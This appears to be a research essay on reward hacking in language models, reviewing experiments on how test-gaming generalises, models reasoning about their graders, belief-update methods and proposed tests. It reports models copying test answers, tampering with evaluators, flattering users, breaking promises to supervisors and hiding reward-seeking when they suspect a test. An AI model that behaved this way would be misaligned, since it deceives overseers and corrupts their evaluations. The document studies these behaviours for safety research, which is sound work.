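To test whether the manipulation spread, Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems, each with up to three visible tests and some hidden ones. They counted a solution as hacking if it copied answers from the visible tests or returned fixed values designed to pass them. The rates below are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

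| Model | Before training on the puzzles | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

The third model, Qwen3-8B, hacked in 3% of cases after imitating the solutions and in 17% after reinforcement learning.

The training had rewarded tampering with the evaluator or its input, while the hacks in this test exploited the evaluator without changing it. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit proxy rewards rather than a specific technique. The two kinds of hack may be more alike than this suggests. Some of o4-mini's cheating solutions returned a fixed "True", and the later measure counted solutions that returned a fixed "True" or "False". A habit of returning fixed values could explain some of the spread from one kind to the other, though it is a less natural explanation for solutions that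 copied particular answers from new tests.

The researchers also penalised Qwen2.5-7B for detected hacking on the puzzles. As they increased the penalty, its rate of hacking on the programming problems fell from 38% to 15%. Denison and colleagues found a similar result when they retrained their model on the early tasks. The drop suggests that the two kinds of hacking shared a cause in Qwen2.5-7B too.

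Another variation of the experiment is evidence against the model having a fixed goal of passing tests. During training, Khalifa and colleagues told the model to exploit the loophole. They removed the instruction when they evaluated it, and the hacking almost vanished. A model that valued a passing verdict for its own sake would have had the same reason to hack without the instruction.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* covers a wider range of exploits. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit in coding problems, then tested them on 13 other types. When instructed to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%.

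The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, so they differed mainly in what they did when nobody asked them to cheat. Separate habits could explain the Qwen model's behaviour but not easily the GPT-OSS model's, since 13 unfamiliar exploits probably don't all resemble practised ones. The same training can therefore give one model a general tendency to cheat while giving another little more than the skill to do so.

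All these exploits made a faulty checking program accept bad code, so they manipulated either the verdict or the evidence for it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward hacking spreads from one kind of task to another. They trained one model to get high scores from a reward model on coding tasks, where it could write expected answers into its code or tamper with the tests' checks. Its rate of sycophancy, defined here as giving up correct answers when a user disagreed, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy instead raised the rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

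A habit of writing expected answers into code seems unlikely to make a model give in to a user. A general aim of pleasing whoever judges its work would explain both behaviors. So would a goal of increasing the stored reward value, if the model believed that agreeing with users brings reward.

But Beigi and colleagues compared these rates with the model's rates before training, not with those of a model trained for as long on honest coding, so some of the change might come from reinforcement learning in general. They also rewarded the model for evading a second program that looked for exploits. This reward, which ordinary training usually doesn't include, may have taught the model to think of its task as deceiving an evaluator.

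### Models that reason about their graders

The goal of scoring well should lead a model to work out who or what is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues list several reports of leading models doing this late in training without special prompting. These reports include the system cards (documents that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and for a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They also include an evaluation of GPT-5.6 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

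According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. The Fable 5 card reports that the model increasingly keeps track of whether its environment can be exploited for reward, and that this can affect what it does. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly concerned with understanding how their scorer worked.

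A model can be aware of a grader without valuing its verdict. It may know what the grader rewards and ignore it, or it may want to help its user and think about the grader only to understand an unclear task. To tell whether a model values the verdict, researchers need to check whether its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

Højmark and colleagues tested this by training copies of the same model on documents that gave opposite accounts of what graders reward. They used several copies from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly sided with the grader when the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. Its preferences between other authorities changed much less.

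The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether a copy from late in training kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or completing the task. This belief had much less effect on a copy from early in training. The same pattern appeared in a test where refusing to falsify reports to a regulator would have bad consequences for the model.

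These results don't fit well with the idea that a model hacks because it sees itself as a cheater. Such a model should break its promise whatever it believes graders want, and perhaps more readily if it believes they want honesty. The results also don't fit well with the idea that each kind of manipulation is a separate habit, because a habit of using a tool would not depend on documents about graders.

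Training a model to reward-hack can produce the same sensitivity. Redwood Research had trained a version of GPT-OSS 120B to hack, and on one choice of coding style the gap between the two copies grew from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the hacking version. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly changed far less. For GPT-OSS 120B, the training seems to have made the model more sensitive to what the grader rewards, even on a style choice where there was nothing to hack.

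A model's visible reasoning is a poor guide to how strongly it is interested in reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* found that sensitivity to beliefs rose over training, but visible signs of reward-seeking did not. The most likely explanation, according to the paper, is that copies from later in training more often suspected that somebody was testing them. One wondered whether a question about graders was a trap to see if it would prioritize its grade over OpenAI. A model that gives the approved answer because it suspects a test looks less interested in reward than it is.

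### What spread implies about the valued component

The idea that a model values success as scored, loosely conceived, explains more of this evidence than any alternative, at least for hacking within tasks. Such a model could go from overriding a test to copying its answers, and from gaming coding tasks to pleasing users, without having a preference between the verdict and the number. The idea also explains why a model that has learned to hack would still try to work out the rules of each new task.

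A goal about the stored number could produce much of the same behavior, but it explains less well the results of tests run after training, when no update depended on the outcome. Khalifa and colleagues' models copied answers from visible tests even though no trainer would read the score. A model that always acts as if it were in training would do the same, but nothing in the experiment suggests that these fairly small models were reasoning about a number in a trainer's memory.

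The spread from gaming a verdict to tampering with evidence or code doesn't refute the idea that models can value distinct parts of the reward process. In nearly all of these experiments, a successful hack improved both the verdict and the stored number, so the results can't show which of the two a model valued, if it distinguished them at all. None of the experiments gave a model a choice between a better verdict with a worse number and a better number with a worse verdict.

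The evidence counts more strongly against the idea that models value one of the narrower components. A model that cared only about one kind of sensor reading would have no reason to edit reward code, seek out an ignorant grader or give in to a mistaken user. Other training might produce such a model, but the training in these experiments probably did not, because it rewarded or demonstrated success as measured by whatever reading, test or judgement each task used.

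The models also differ from one another, so a single explanation probably doesn't fit them all. After the same fine-tuning, GPT-OSS 20B exploited unfamiliar flaws unprompted and Qwen 3 32B mostly didn't. GPT-4.1 began to misbehave more broadly after learning harmless tricks, while Golechha and colleagues' models did so unevenly. Several of these causes might also operate in a single model. It might act from habit on familiar tests, care about the grader where the scoring is unclear, and see itself as a cheater, which would matter mainly when its work isn't being scored.

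## Experiments that could tell the cases apart

A coding agent that falsifies its timer log might value the log, the rating or the number. Watching it do this repeatedly would not rule any of them out. To tell them apart, researchers need a task in which the agent can improve one of the three only by leaving the other two unchanged.

### Cutting the links

Suppose the agent has cut the program's running time to 10 seconds and can run one more command before the episode ends. The timer has written "10.0 seconds" and won't run again. The reward model will still read the log, but for this task it is instructed to rate only the readability of a saved copy of the code, and it would give 0.5. The developers have switched off the script that copies ratings into the table and have entered a score of 0.5 by hand, which the trainer will use. The agent knows all this.

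| Command | Real running time | Timer log | Rating | Number in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a faster version of the program | 5 s | 10.0 s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edit the log | 10 s | 5.0 s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loosen the grading instructions | 10 s | 10.0 s | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Edit the table | 10 s | 10.0 s | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Each command improves one column without changing the others. Under the upstream rule, an agent can normally serve its goal by acting on any earlier link, but here changing an earlier link doesn't affect the later ones, so the agent has to act directly on the thing it values.

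| What drives the agent | Chain intact, only the log writable | Links cut, four commands | Links cut, first choice removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values real speed | Leaves the log alone | Installs the faster version | No preference |
| Values a short time in the log | Falsifies the log | Edits the log | No preference |
| Values the rating | Falsifies the log | Loosens the instructions | No preference |
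| Values the stored number | Falsifies the log | Edits the table | No preference |
| Values success as scored, loosely conceived | Falsifies the log | Divides its choices among the last three commands | Moves to another of them |
| Has a habit of editing text logs | Falsifies the log | Edits the log | No preference |

The habit and the goal about the log predict the same behavior. Researchers could separate them by moving the timer's record from a text file to a database that the agent has never had to edit. The behavior should then disappear if it is only a habit, but an agent with the goal should find the new record.

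Installing the faster version is also the safe choice for an agent that wants a high score but fears punishment. Researchers should therefore also offer the three kinds of interference in pairs, without the honest option. They can then check whether the agent's preferences are consistent. An agent that prefers editing the log to loosening the instructions, and loosening the instructions to editing the table, should prefer editing the log to editing the table.

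Cutting a link raises a harder problem, because it may change what the agent values. An agent that values "the log that decides my rating" might stop valuing the log once it no longer decides anything. The design reduces this problem by keeping each part in use. The reward model still reads the log and issues a rating, and the trainer still uses the table. But only the table still affects the weights, so an agent that values whatever currently affects the weights would edit the table, as would an agent that values the table itself. To separate the two, a further version could have the trainer read its score from a new file while the old table stayed on display. An agent that valued whatever affects the weights would switch to the new file.

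### Trials, precision and mixed goals

Suppose an agent has to choose between the log and the table, and edits the table in 120 of 200 trials. The standard error of that 60% is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 7 percentage points either side, from 53% to 67%. This rules out indifference, but the preference could be slight or fairly strong. Halving the interval would take 800 trials.

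The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't. If the 200 trials are ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, and attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The interval then grows to about 9 points either side and only just excludes 50%. Adding tasks would narrow it more than adding attempts at each task.

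A 60% preference might also be real rather than a noisy version of 100%. Redwood Research describes the misalignment of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", so a test should allow for an agent that cares about several components to different degrees. A standard model of choice can estimate those degrees. If P_A and P_B are the probabilities of choosing options A and B, then

ln(P_A / P_B) = w_S ΔS + w_V ΔV + w_N ΔN

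where ΔS, ΔV and ΔN are the differences between A and B in the sensor reading, the verdict and the stored number, and each w is the weight that the agent gives to that component. Suppose the agent is indifferent between raising its rating by 0.2 and raising its number by 0.4. Then 0.2 w_V = 0.4 w_N, so the rating carries twice the weight of the number. Estimating the weights requires options that trade one component against another, such as a better rating with a lower number.

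### Why the prompt is a poor place for the set-up

These experiments depend on the agent believing what the researchers tell it about the links. The easiest way to tell it is in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes using this method on a simpler question. The researchers added a note to short coding tasks stating that the grader preferred one style of code and that someone else, such as the model's users, preferred the opposite.

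The test worked on models explicitly instructed to please a particular authority above all others, but it failed to measure how reward-seeking changed during training. The note's effect did not grow between an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, and in many comparisons it shrank. In many answers, the model ignored the note unless it was also told to consider it. The result also depended on whether the note was in the user's message or the developer's instructions, and the placement with the stronger effect varied by model.

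The late checkpoint reasoned more about the purpose of the test, so it was hard to tell whether the note caused its choices. Occasionally a model recognised the conflict as a test and openly chose against the grader. A prompt explaining the broken links between a timer, a reward model and a score table would probably make models at least as suspicious.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The alternative that Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published in July 2026 puts the belief into the model's weights. It has five steps:

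1. Choose a harmless feature of code with two opposite forms. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop.
2. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another authority, such as users, prefers loops.
3. Have a language model turn the description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, and train one copy of the model on them.
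4. Train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The grader gap is the difference between the two rates:

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

R is the rate of feature f, G is the grader and D is the other authority, and the subscripts show what each prefers. If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model followed the other authority's preference instead.

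*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* used documents describing four authorities' preferences about three features of code. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it. Each preference of each authority had about 4,600 documents, matched for total length so that no authority got more coverage. The documents never showed an AI system acting on the preferences, because the model might simply imitate it.

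The researchers added the second authority because an earlier version of the experiment failed. They first taught models about one authority at a time, and behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority they chose. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that wants to help its users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes users like that style too. It can't easily assume this if the documents say that users want the opposite.

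For many comparisons the researchers measured the gap in log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), instead of percentage points. A feature that already appears in 90% of answers can rise by at most 10 percentage points. In log-odds, every doubling of the odds counts equally, so a rise from 50% to 67% is about the same size as one from 90% to 95%.

### Testing the method on models with known aims

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers built three model organisms from GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they told the model to act for that authority in tasks where pleasing each of the three required different behavior, and kept the attempts in which it complied. They then rewrote the model's reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared to be its own goal, removed the instruction, and trained a copy of the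 model on the result.

On short Python tasks, every organism sided with the authority it had learned to please. For example, the grader organism showed a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users. On three other sets of coding tasks, the user organism leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the organism rather than the method, because the original model already leaned that way and the user organism was the least thoroughly trained. The gap had moved towards users on all four sets after training, which supports their explanation. But a method with a built-in bias towards the grader would produce the same pattern, so a change in the gap is more trustworthy than its absolute size.

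The document training also weakened the traits it was supposed to reveal. The organisms acted for their chosen authority in 67% to 72% of 54 test cases before the training, and in 37% to 46% afterwards. Each organism still favoured its own authority over the other two, but the training might erase a weaker goal.

Redwood Research's two reward-hacking models, which had learned to edit unit tests, provide a more independent check. In GPT-OSS 120B, the average grader gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that the GPT-OSS model had absorbed its training more deeply. The documents never mentioned unit-test cheating, so a habit of editing tests doesn't explain the change in coding style.

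### Results from o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run without safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

For each pair that included the grader, the researchers estimated a probability that rounds to 1.000, accounting for sampling noise, that the average gap had grown between the first and last checkpoints. But on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained relative to users was only 0.17.

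A later checkpoint might show a larger gap just because its reasoning mentions the documents more often. Mentions did increase, and in the ten sets of tasks with alignment themes, the share of the longest pieces of reasoning that mentioned the documents rose from about 1% to 11%. When the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets, so the comparison is fragile. The trend also comes from a single training run.

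The method's most striking result came from the test where the model needs a tool it has promised not to use. For this test, the documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
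|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as the copy in the 87% cell. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore barely changed its behaviour, while learning the opposite made it mostly honest. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking less common, perhaps because they all discussed honesty at length. The test about falsified reports also showed a small gap between the two sets of documents on the early checkpoint and a large gap on the late one.

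### Splitting the grader into its parts

In these experiments, the grader is a single authority, and a model would follow the grader's coding preferences whether it valued the verdict or the stored number. The results therefore don't show whether the model values the approval, the number, or either one as a means to something else. They are evidence against a goal that concerns only a timer log, because writing comprehensions to please a grader doesn't shorten a logged time.

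The same method could compare the sensor, the evaluator and the database two at a time. One set of documents could report that a fault makes the timer log a shorter time for code with double quotation marks, although it runs no faster, while the reward model ignores the time and rates single quotation marks higher. Another set could report that the reward model rates single quotation marks 0.1 higher but a bug in the storage script then subtracts 0.2, leaving the stored number 0.1 lower. A third set, comparing the sensor with the database, could report that the timer logs a shorter time for one style, the reward model rates both the same, and a bug in the script raises the stored number for the other. Swapping the two styles throughout gives the second copy in each pair.

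| What the model values | Log against rating | Rating against number | Log against number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short time in the log | Sides with the log | No gap | Sides with the log |
| The rating | Sides with the rating | Sides with the rating | No gap |
| The stored number | Sides with the rating | Sides with the number | Sides with the number |
| Success as scored, loosely conceived | No steady preference | No steady preference | No steady preference |

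In the first pairing, a model that values the number follows the rating because the script still copies it. The second column matters most because it separates the rating from the number. With three pairings, three features of code and two directions, each checkpoint would need 18 copies.

A result showing no gap would be hard to interpret. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* warns that it could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the experiment was poorly set up, and the researchers had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results. Models also know much more about users and graders than about storage scripts. So a model might fail to act on a bug in the script because it didn't think of doing so while writing code.

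Asking the model what it remembers is a partial check, but memory seems to depend on a model's aims. After training on both sets of documents, the organism that pleased OpenAI's leadership recalled the leadership's preference almost perfectly but the European law's only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the documents about the law alone, its recall of the law's preference rose to 100%. Poor recall of the storage script might therefore mean that a model doesn't care about the stored number, and not just that the test is flawed.

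### Organisms that each value one component

To learn what a real preference for the number looks like, researchers would need models that have one. They could adapt the method used to make the three organisms. They would place a model in tasks with cut links, tell it to care only about the log, and keep the attempts in which it raised only the log. They would then rewrite the reasoning in those attempts, remove the instruction, and train a copy of the model on the result. They would do the same for the rating and the number.

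The links must be cut during this training as well as in the test. Otherwise, an agent that learned to falsify logs could just as well have learned to seek ratings. The training tasks should also use many kinds of sensor, reward model and storage, with some kept back for testing, so that a model can't succeed by learning to edit one kind of file. A fourth copy, trained only in that narrow habit, would show whether the test distinguishes a habit from a goal. Researchers who don't know which copy is which should then run the tests.

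Model organisms trained by imitation may have only shallow preferences, a concern the Apollo and OpenAI researchers have about their own. Reinforcement learning might produce deeper preferences. But if researchers reward a model for raising the logged value, they have to send that reward to the trainer as some number, and the model may come to value this number and treat the log as a means to it.

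Ordinary training also can't easily select for the earlier components. Undetected tampering never gives a goal about the log or the rating an advantage over a goal about the number, as the comparison of editable links showed. Training with an editable score table could therefore produce a model that values the number, but it would produce a model that values only the log only if the model's starting point or the simplicity of that goal favored it. Redwood Research expects reward-seeking organisms to be easy to produce by fairly natural means if reward-seeking is common at all. This is more plausible for reward-seekers in general than for a matched set with one organism for each component.

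### Honest tests

Developers could also test a model without deceiving it. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, they put the model in an isolated container, offer it full control of its weights and training process, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model would probably understand that doing so might stop the developers from releasing it. A reward-on-the-episode seeker shouldn't mind, because it cares only about reward in the current episode. A schemer has plans that depend on being released, so it has a reason to leave its reward unchanged.

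If the developers cut the links between the components, the same offer could show which one the model values. They would give the model control of the timer log, the grading instructions and the table, and explain that changing one will not affect the others. They could also include two copies of the score, one for their own charts and one for the update, to see which the model changes.

The result depends heavily on whether the model believes the developers. It may expect them to interrupt as soon as it does something they dislike, and then to train against it. Redwood suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to trust them, but isn't confident that either would work. Keeping the promise also has a drawback, because letting the score stand will reinforce the tampering. Developers could accept that in a copy of the model and delete the copy afterwards.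 They could tell the model this in advance, since a reward-on-the-episode seeker loses nothing if it is deleted.

A maximum score is not conclusive either. A helpful model might reasonably take the offer as permission, since the container is sealed and nobody gets hurt. The test would be more informative if the model could take the reward only by doing something a helpful model would want to avoid, such as deleting a user's only copy of a program. But a model that refused might still value reward, only less than it values the program.

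### Suspicion, difficulty and training against the test

Putting the beliefs into a model's weights reduces its suspicion but may not remove it. The Apollo and OpenAI researchers used other models to scan about 80,000 answers for signs that a model thought its new beliefs had been planted, then checked the highest-scoring answers by hand and found one such case. The scan could detect only doubts that a model wrote down, and more capable models may become better at noticing when a planted belief doesn't fit with the rest of what they know.

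Even without any documents, the wishes of users and developers can still affect the results of the cut-link test. An agent given a command for editing the log may conclude that the people who provided it want the log edited. Stating what the user wants, and varying whether the developers permit interference, would help to separate a preference from obedience. The documents about the timer's fault must state that code runs no faster with double quotation marks, because otherwise a model that wants fast programs would also switch to them.

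Differences in difficulty are easier to measure. Suppose the agent succeeds in 98% of trials when told to edit the log but only 80% when told to edit the table. It might then choose the log because that edit is more likely to succeed. Researchers can reduce such differences by turning each action into a single short command and shuffling the order and names of the commands. They can't so easily equalise how bad the actions look. Rewriting a grader's instructions may seem more serious than changing one line of a log, and safety training may have discouraged one more than the other. For this reason, a change in choices between two checkpoints, or between an organism and its original, is stronger evidence than one model's choices alone.

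All of these tests lose their value if developers train against them. When a reward-seeker gets a low score for taking the reward in an honest test, it may learn that such offers are traps, and will then pass every later test without any change in what it values. Redwood warns that this kind of training could also favour models that are more patient, or that want lasting influence and are willing to give up reward for it. Developers also select for these things if they discard each model that fails and train another until one passes.

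Keeping a test out of training is simple in principle but can be hard for developers in a race. If training keeps producing misaligned models, a test kept out of training will keep detecting them. Developers must then release a visibly misaligned model, train against the test, or fall behind their competitors, a situation Redwood calls a "triple bind".

### What interpretability could add

Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations, and could help identify a goal that isn't clear from the model's choices. Finding a representation of the log, the rating or the number while the agent decides what to do would be only weak evidence that the agent values that thing, because an agent that values the number also has to think about the log if it plans to raise the number by falsifying the log.

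Changing a representation and seeing whether the choice changes would be more useful. Suppose researchers could suppress the agent's belief that the log affects the rating, while leaving its other beliefs alone. An agent that values the log would still falsify it, but one that values the rating or the number would no longer have a reason to. Suppressing the belief that the rating affects the number would then distinguish an agent that values the rating from one that values the number. This is the cut-link test with the link cut inside the model, so the prompt contains nothing odd for the model to notice.

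*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports a related experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the representation of a grader in its model Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is evidence that the representation influences what the model does. However, the evidence concerns graders in general, and a model may have no separate representation of a number in a trainer's memory.

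The component-specific organisms would be well suited to developing such tools, because researchers would know which component each one was trained to value. A tool that works on them might still fail on a goal that arose by itself, as a probe did when Wen and colleagues tried it on their misleading programs. If a tool and the cut-link test identified the same component in a model that nobody had trained to value it, the two results together would be stronger evidence than either alone, provided that developers had used neither method in training.
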